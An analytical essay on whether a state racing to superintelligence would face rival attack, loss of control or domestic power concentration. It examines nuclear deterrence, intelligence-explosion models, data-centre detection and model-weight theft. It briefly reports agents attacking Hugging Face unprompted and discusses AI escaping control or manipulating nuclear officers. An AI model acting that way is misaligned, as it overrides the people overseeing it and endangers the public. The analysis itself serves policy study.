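# Obstacles facing a state that races to build superintelligence first

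## Why a state would race to superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it or knows for certain that it can be built. But since 2024, some influential people in the American AI industry and in Washington have argued that the United States must build it before China does. Others reply that a state that tried would face several obstacles, any of which could ruin it. Its rivals might catch up or attack. The system might escape its makers' control, or the few people who command it might gain unchecked power at home.

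Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Many documents in this debate refer to AGI where the argument needs superintelligence, so it helps to notice which term a writer uses. An *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI, would take a state from AGI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that predicted dates for AGI have quickly moved earlier since then. It also gives the sceptics' main point, that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

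*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A state is *racing* if it tries to reach superintelligence before its rivals and puts speed above its other aims. Wanting better AI than China's isn't enough. A state's *lead* over a rival is the time the rival would need to match the state's present capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from late 2026, puts China about six to seven months behind the United States.

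Very few actors could build superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only well-resourced states that control AI labs, data centres and chip factories could attempt the first project. That means the United States with its allies, and possibly China. A private firm with enough computing power might also build it first, since private firms run the leading American labs. But such a firm would depend on some state's power grid and chip supply, and that state could take over the project. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will in the long run let many actors build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The first project would still need these resources, though, and the argument for racing concerns only that project.

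### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for racing is short:

1. The first state to have superintelligence gains a *decisive military advantage*, meaning superiority so great that rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, could no longer deter or resist it.
2. Rival governments know this, or soon will, and will try to get superintelligence themselves.
3. Coming second would leave a state at its rival's mercy, which no state can accept.
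4. So the state should make sure that it comes first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave perhaps the fullest version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He supports the first premise with the example of the Gulf War. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological gap of 20 to 30 years, which included guided munitions, better sensors and tank sights, and early stealth. He stresses that none of this technology was unfathomable. If billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, he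 argues, then a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might open a similar gap. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold against a nuclear power too. This is the most contested step in his argument.

His second premise was a forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI as AI revenue surged and software engineers began to automate their own work. He didn't claim that China was already racing in 2024. Once it woke up, he argued, the Party would have a clear way to compete, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and Chinese-made chips seemed only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's. He acknowledged that Beijing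 might blunder, or might hold AI back with regulation because it saw a threat to the Party, but he wouldn't count on it.

Aschenbrenner argues that second place is intolerable because a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, people rebelled or rulers died. Superintelligence could give a dictator a robotic army and police programmed for perfect obedience, and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty, so nothing would be left to end his rule. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends. He bases his case on not knowing what the right values are, and so wanting a world that can still correct its mistakes, rather than on the superiority of American values.

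Aschenbrenner also treats the danger of losing control as a reason to hurry, and this is the argument critics most need to answer. A country two years ahead can stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, while a country two months ahead can't. He calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. A treaty would be preferable, but he thinks it fanciful because, if a few months decide everything, each side can break out of the treaty with a crash programme and knows that the other can too. He proposes that the United States win clearly first and negotiate afterwards. Once China sees that it has lost, the United States would offer non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for a regime of non-proliferation and safety rules.

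Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a milder case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting AI for "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits to any country that joined. Eventually, he argued, even the worst adversaries would be better off taking the deal than fighting. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. But he wrote about "powerful AI", not superintelligence, and he thought even a temporary advantage would be worth having. Katzke and Futerman interpret him as advocating a race to superintelligence, which is a bit stronger than what he wrote.

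The third text is an official recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This text, too, refers to AGI rather than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that the recommendation hadn't moved policy much, and that most of Washington wanted a general technological edge over China, not a race to superintelligence.

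### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's position has moved. In December 2025 Anthropic was still making the case for competing with China. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2026 Amodei wrote, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead, and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power and need only avoid squandering it.

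In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions for a slowdown: it must not let China overtake, and the restrictions on chips and the protection against model theft must stay or get stronger. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent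 full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei has kept the third premise but dropped the usual conclusion. He wants the United States ahead but no longer wants it to put speed first, so he isn't recommending a race in the strict sense. ChinaTalk's analysis is fairly encouraging about whether a country can slow down and stay ahead. In its account, Chinese labs gain so much from following closely behind American ones that they would slow down too if the American labs did.

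Not everyone accepts even the part he kept. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious doctrine that allows no questioning or contrary evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". That criticism seems fair of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but less fair of Aschenbrenner, who explains how the danger would arise.

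### The reply: grant the premises

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a racing state would still face three successive barriers to victory. First, its nuclear-armed rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may go to war to stop it. Second, if the project survives that, the state may lose control of a system that it built in a hurry and that is stronger than the world's armies. Third, if the state keeps control, the few people who command the system will have the same decisive advantage over their own country, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy may end it.

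Philosophers call this an internal critique, which takes an opponent's premises as given and shows what else follows from them. Nobody has to settle how powerful superintelligence would be. If the derivation works, anyone who holds the premises must also accept the dangers, and can't dismiss them as science fiction while treating the prize as real. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* similarly claims that the entente strategy harms American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

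But an internal critique takes its opponents' premises as given, so it can't show that the dangers are real. If superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, the argument for racing fails, and so does much of the argument about the barriers, though rivals might still attack over an advantage they only believed in. The critique also applies only to people who hold the premises in the form the critics give them. Katzke and Futerman say the advantage must come from an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since rivals would otherwise keep pace or interfere in time, and they rely on this speed again when they argue that control would be hard. Aschenbrenner also expects great speed, but he says that no godlike advances are necessary and that a lead of a year or more might be enough. An advocate of racing could adopt that slower version and dispute the reasoning that depends on extreme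 speed.

Even if racing is extremely dangerous, whether a state should race depends on the alternative. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would be just as bad, whether or not China kept control. If the United States cares only about its survival, it will build ASI, because 10% is less than 20%. The barriers facing a racing state therefore justify restraint only if the state can reduce the risk from China by some means other than winning the race.

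Aschenbrenner had already conceded much of the danger. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous and that a win by a narrow margin would probably be pyrrhic, so he argued for a big lead. Katzke and Futerman think a big lead would itself frighten a rival into attacking. Their main disagreement with him is less about AI than about how states behave when they are losing.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar verdict, but their three risks are slightly different: losing the race, war and loss of control. Losing the race is worth adding to the list of barriers, because a state that can't hold its lead won't face the others as the winner. Rendall and colleagues mention the danger of an American dictatorship in one sentence, as an objection to Aschenbrenner. They also doubt one of his less prominent assumptions, that the United States would want a safety regime if it won.

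### Whether the United States and China are racing

American leaders talk as though they are in a race. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump refused calls for a slower pace, although the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the issue. The government has since set up an incident hotline with China.

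US policy does not fit well with the talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's check of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, Dubach finds that the forecasts were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, and that commercial deals and looser controls diverge from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A government that truly believed the first premise would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to overtake it. Either Washington doesn't believe the premise or, as seems more likely, different parts of the government believe different things.

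The evidence on China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues say that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of such a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of them sincere and some perhaps not. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in the resulting policies. They cite ChinaTalk's April 2025 article *Is China racing to AGI?* in support of this view. They also cite evidence against it, an October 2025 article in which NBC News reported in the headline that China is "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Such talk is worth watching, but American companies have talked that way for years without it becoming state policy.

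China's position behind the leader doesn't show whether it is racing to build superintelligence. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. Following closely takes fewer resources than leading, so a state might do it because it has no interest in racing, or because it badly wants to win but is short of chips. Beijing does object to being kept behind. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's hegemony.

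On balance, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view looks right for the period it covers, though a secret Chinese project would look much the same from outside. The second premise is therefore still a prediction, as it was in 2024. The United States could make it come true, since China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is racing.

Part of the confusion comes from treating several contests as a single "AI race." Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why the best model should count for more than manufacturing, energy, engineering talent or alliances. Katzke and Futerman argue that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by inventing it first, and that its rivals can probably keep up if the spread is gradual. States can therefore compete over models, over chips and electricity,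 over adoption by industry and over military use, and a country can be ahead in one contest and behind in another. The United States and China compete in most of these. The sale of H200 chips makes sense as a way to compete for the world chip market, but very little sense if the goal is to reach superintelligence first.

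## Whether superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage

The case for racing depends most on its first premise, that the first state with superintelligence could overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The best army or the richest economy isn't enough to do that. The United States has a vastly bigger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, but it still can't safely invade.

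The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that before nuclear weapons, a country like North Korea, with 7% of America's population, would have been more or less helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its rulers can threaten to destroy cities even while they are losing on the battlefield, and American superiority hasn't even forced them to stop building the weapons.

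A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons works only if some of the weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a first strike a *second-strike capability*. Fearon compares a war between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength help to decide, and a conflict between states with second-strike capabilities to an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

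A decisive military advantage over a nuclear power has to include a way to take away its second strike. An economic or general technological lead doesn't do that by itself, though it could matter in smaller ways. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks AI-enhanced targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious advantage, but it wouldn't put the United States itself at China's mercy, and the argument for racing depends on an advantage that large.

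Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very fast leap in military capability and defeated existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They don't try to show that either condition would hold.

### How fast a lead could grow

The value of a lead depends on how much AI improves during it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. At that rate, a state six months ahead has algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency tripled every month, they would be 729 times as efficient. This is roughly why people who expect an intelligence explosion think a short lead could be decisive, although efficient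 algorithms are not themselves weapons.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, reply that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If each discovery is harder to make than the last, AIs that do research can keep getting better while progress slows down. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more people or chips. They call such a speedup a self-sustaining acceleration, and use "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme mathematical case where capabilities become infinite in finite time.

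Their model has a loop with three links:

1. More research effort produces better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable AI models.
3. More capable models add to the research effort.

Economists call the strength of each of the loop's three links its elasticity, the percentage by which the link's output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, because each round of improvement then produces a bigger one, and fades if the product is below 1.

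Cunningham and colleagues put the link from research to algorithms at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5, on a scale they derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The product of all three links exceeds 1 only if the link from capability back to research is stronger than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

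The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet shown that AI made engineers any faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since the engineers were estimating their own productivity.

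This calculation is rough, as the researchers who made it acknowledge. They also think the return per point has been rising. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a 2026 note for METR, they considered possible bottlenecks, such as data and computing power, and concluded that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

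Some of the best evidence for fast AI progress comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

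In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did no work entirely on its own in any measured area.

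That's a striking rise in six months, even allowing for the company using its own model as the judge. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Amodei may well have been right when he wrote in September that AI was speeding up its own development, but a speed-up of less than double is far from an intelligence explosion.

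One possible reason so much automation hasn't done more is that AI does the easy parts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and starts with the low-hanging fruit. Another possible reason is that experiments need chips, and more or cleverer researchers don't create more chips. Neither obstacle has to last, because better agents can make the harder improvements and money from AI sales can buy more chips.

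A government might not notice when an intelligence explosion began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research much as epidemiologists model a disease, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when improvements amplify one another from one generation of AI to the next. In that model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

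A fast leap is therefore a real possibility, and more plausible than when Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024. But nobody has shown that one is under way, and a state that races because it expects one is gambling.

### Whether the advantage would come from slow adoption instead

An opposing view holds that the advantage a technology gives depends on how well a country uses it, and that using it well takes a long time. Katzke and Futerman say that rivals can probably keep up if AI spreads gradually. For this claim they draw on an article by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), which treats AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology.

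Fearon points out that even if an AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and organise production, and an army would have to change its training and tactics. These steps take time because each involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. He thinks AI's biggest military effect may be on the defence industry, and that the country best at reorganising its industry will gain the most. That ability would depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

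AI adoption looks slow so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that AI revenue is about one-thousandth the size of the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

Today's adoption figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, because they describe tools that people have to learn to use. A superintelligence could direct robots and run factories by itself, so it might not have to wait for companies to reorganise. But it would still need time to build thousands of submarine-hunting drones and missile interceptors.

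Unlike new military hardware, a new way to break into a computer doesn't need a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in "narrow" capabilities than in "broad" ones. By narrow they mean tasks in which an AI can quickly check its own results, such as programming and mathematics. Finding flaws in computer systems seems to be one of these tasks. If superintelligence did produce a sudden military advantage, it would probably appear first in cyberattack, well before a new fleet or missile shield. This matters for deterrence because nuclear forces also depend on computers.

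### What a disarming strike would take

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find and destroy its submarines at sea and its mobile launchers on land before they fire. It also has to destroy the missile silos, the bombers (some of which may be in the air) and any buried stores of warheads. It can try to cut the links that carry the order to retaliate, and it has to intercept whatever the rival still launches.

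To be confident of destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, an attacker needs near-certain success against each warhead. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Raising the chance of destroying each warhead to 99.9% raises the overall chance to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. For 99% confidence that none survives, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance against each warhead.

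| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 500 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | less than 1% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

The attacker also has to know which row of this table applies. It would take about 300 consecutive successful tests to be reasonably confident of a 99% success rate, and about 3,000 to be confident of 99.9%. Fearon's main objection is that nobody can run such tests. A navy can practise following submarines in peacetime, but it can't rehearse destroying all of a rival's submarines, launchers and silos at once. Simulations rely on assumptions about the things the attacker doesn't know. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chances in a one-time operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

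The defender can also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be too hard for any possible computer, and that decoys can make it harder still. Commanders can choose routes and hiding places at random, so no intelligence can predict them without more information. Fearon adds that if new sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

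This calculation, however, treats each warhead's survival as independent of the others', which is wrong if a single event, such as a cyberattack on command links, can disable them all. Suppose that such an attack has a 90% chance of preventing any launch, and that if it fails, the attacker falls back on a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each of the 100 warheads. The chance of no retaliation is then about 94%, instead of 37%. With 500 warheads, the strike alone would almost certainly leave some intact, but the chance of no retaliation is still about 90%, because building more warheads doesn't protect against an attack that disables all of them.

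A cyberattack that cuts a rival's links to its nuclear weapons is probably the best case for thinking that AI could defeat deterrence, since it needs only one success, in software. Fearon answers that nuclear systems are already considerably separated from outside networks, and that states could separate them much more strictly. They could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A cut link would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact. In an emergency, a state could program missiles in advance to need no further instructions, though Fearon calls this dangerous and compares it to *Dr. Strangelove*. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and suggest that weaker states that are losing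 ground might want something similar.

Fearon thinks that near-perfect missile defence is even harder than a disarming strike, because the defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and arrive among decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would leave a rival other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon suggests that a government could manage this, since drug smugglers get huge quantities past the border, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

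Together, these arguments make a disarming strike look very unattractive, at least against a state with a large and varied arsenal. But a state facing an intelligence explosion might not have time for many of the countermeasures, such as redesigning its command system or putting submarines in a lake. The attacker also needs time if its plan depends on new hardware, but a cyberattack might leave the defender with only the precautions it had already taken. Fearon himself concedes that a one-sided ability to disable a rival's military computers could greatly help an attacker in the short run, though he is discussing conventional war and doesn't know whether such an ability is realistic.

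The other weakness in Fearon's argument is that he holds the attacker to a very high standard, when a leader willing to lose a city or two doesn't need a perfect strike. Fearon grants that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, but he doubts that many leaders would think the gain worth the risk. Most wouldn't, but a leader who was sure a rival was about to gain permanent control might accept losses that would otherwise be unthinkable.

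### Whether anyone can say what a superintelligence couldn't do

Some scholars think this whole way of reasoning is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed "to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could list every way another gorilla might attack and never think of a rifle. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can properly conceive of it, when people couldn't easily conceive of viruses before modern medicine either.

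Fearon argues that if we may imagine any power the laws of physics allow, we can invent endless threats and no defence will ever be good enough. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It couldn't, he says, travel faster than light, predict a coin toss without the necessary information, or forecast the course of a war that depends on countless small events. He concedes a large exception for AI that could control people's minds, or brainwash and blackmail the officers who run a nuclear force. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, though he considers near-universal mind control fanciful.

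Humans overpowered gorillas without becoming better at what gorillas do, and this comparison exposes a gap in Geist's argument. A limit on computing applies only to an attacker who has to do the computation. Geist may be right that no computer could find every submarine, but an attacker who had corrupted the people who send the launch orders wouldn't need to find any.

But the comparison doesn't show how likely such a route is, and it gives no support to a state that plans to rely on one. Deudney and Singh's argument can justify a good deal of fear, since a government has reason to fear a method it can't rule out. But it can justify very little confidence, because a government needs good reason to think that a particular method will work before it can count on winning.

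Fearon points out that if superintelligence would have godlike powers, racing to build it would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough to trust even one's own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues think the real question in that case is whether humans would stay in control at all. The case for racing depends on a superintelligence strong enough to defeat a nuclear arsenal but weak enough for a government to command. Such a system may be possible, but neither the limits Fearon describes nor Deudney and Singh's comparison with God gives a reason to expect one.

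On present evidence, a decisive advantage over a major nuclear power seems possible but unlikely, at least in the first months after a state builds superintelligence. It would be most plausible if the intelligence explosion were very fast, the attack came through software or people, and the victim had done little to prepare. The attacker would have better odds against a small or badly protected arsenal.

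Governments may not see it that way, and they will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, regardless of what it can do. Rendall and colleagues warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. This danger is greater because no one can test a disarming strike beforehand. That should discourage a state from attempting one, but it also means that a frightened rival can't check whether its own weapons would survive.

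## Whether a state can hide its project and keep its lead

Even if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, a racing state would have to build it well before its rivals did. A rival that notices the project early has time to react. Rivals can also steal the finished model or the methods behind it, or catch up by studying what the front-runner publishes and sells.

### Finding the project

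The biggest AI data centres are very hard to hide, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI has mapped 96 of them from public sources. Together they have room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, which is more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its researchers estimate how much power a site can use by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they found Amazon's data centres in Mississippi when they knew only that the sites were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

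Smaller data centres are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can still find most of those with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts but fits into a fairly small building, where a row of cooling towers looks odd because only 3% of American commercial buildings below a certain size have one. A site a tenth as big can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

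Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 chips, though hiding one would be difficult. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such a site would need about 130 megawatts, which reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A state might therefore be able to generate the power in secret.

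The state would also have to get the chips. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 each.

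The largest known data centres use more than 1,000 megawatts, a hundred times the size below which detection becomes unreliable. If the first superintelligence needs hardware on that scale, rivals will almost certainly detect it.

Rivals may see a data centre without knowing what it is for. A satellite image doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. The United States has many giant commercial data centres, so it could take over computing power in these publicly known buildings instead of building a secret one.

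Better algorithms are even harder to see. If they keep getting three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 90,000 chips today will take about 10,000 in two years. This mostly helps followers to hide, since the front-runner will want to use all its chips to get further ahead. But the front-runner could also make a breakthrough on the hardware it already has, and a rival watching for new cooling towers wouldn't notice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the related point that as countries in a pause agreement build up computing power, one that cheats can catch up with the frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond.

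A rival needs human sources to learn about a breakthrough, since spies, careless employees and whistleblowers can reveal what a satellite can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that whistleblowers could be useful even if a developer split its work among many small sites. Staff movements are another clue, and several proposals for policing AI agreements include tracking where researchers work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks among the common objections to the idea that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, the reasoning being that building superintelligence would take a huge workforce. That objection weakens as AI does more of the research, because fewer people have to know.

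Katzke and Futerman think it unlikely that the United States could get close to superintelligence without China realising it. They are probably right that China would know about the project, but it is much less clear that China would know how close the project was to success.

### Theft of weights and methods

*Model weights* are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner worries about their theft as much as any critic of racing. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that if the United States can't keep the weights secure, it is building AGI for the Chinese Communist Party. He compares such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

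RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, from 2024, is the standard work on preventing the theft of a model's weights. It identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, and grades defences on five levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 should be enough against cybercrime gangs or disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that a foreign state has made a priority target.

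In a talk titled *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs had roughly finished level 2 and were moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This is one person's guess, and the labs don't publish such ratings. But if she is roughly right, the labs can't yet stop the attacker that matters most in a race.

Work on level 5 is at an early stage. The first revision of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), describes defences that could plausibly stop even attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the labs' security teams are trying to improve security without slowing development. A state that puts speed first would face the same conflict between security and speed, probably more severely.

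The public record may well understate how much theft has occurred. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 20 specialists, who thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of getting secrets through people. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. The specialists' example was the attention mechanism, part of the transformer design behind modern language models. They thought it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

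Stolen training methods are also useful for longer than stolen weights, because a rival can use a better method to improve every model it builds afterwards. Stolen weights give it only one model, though it can use that model immediately.

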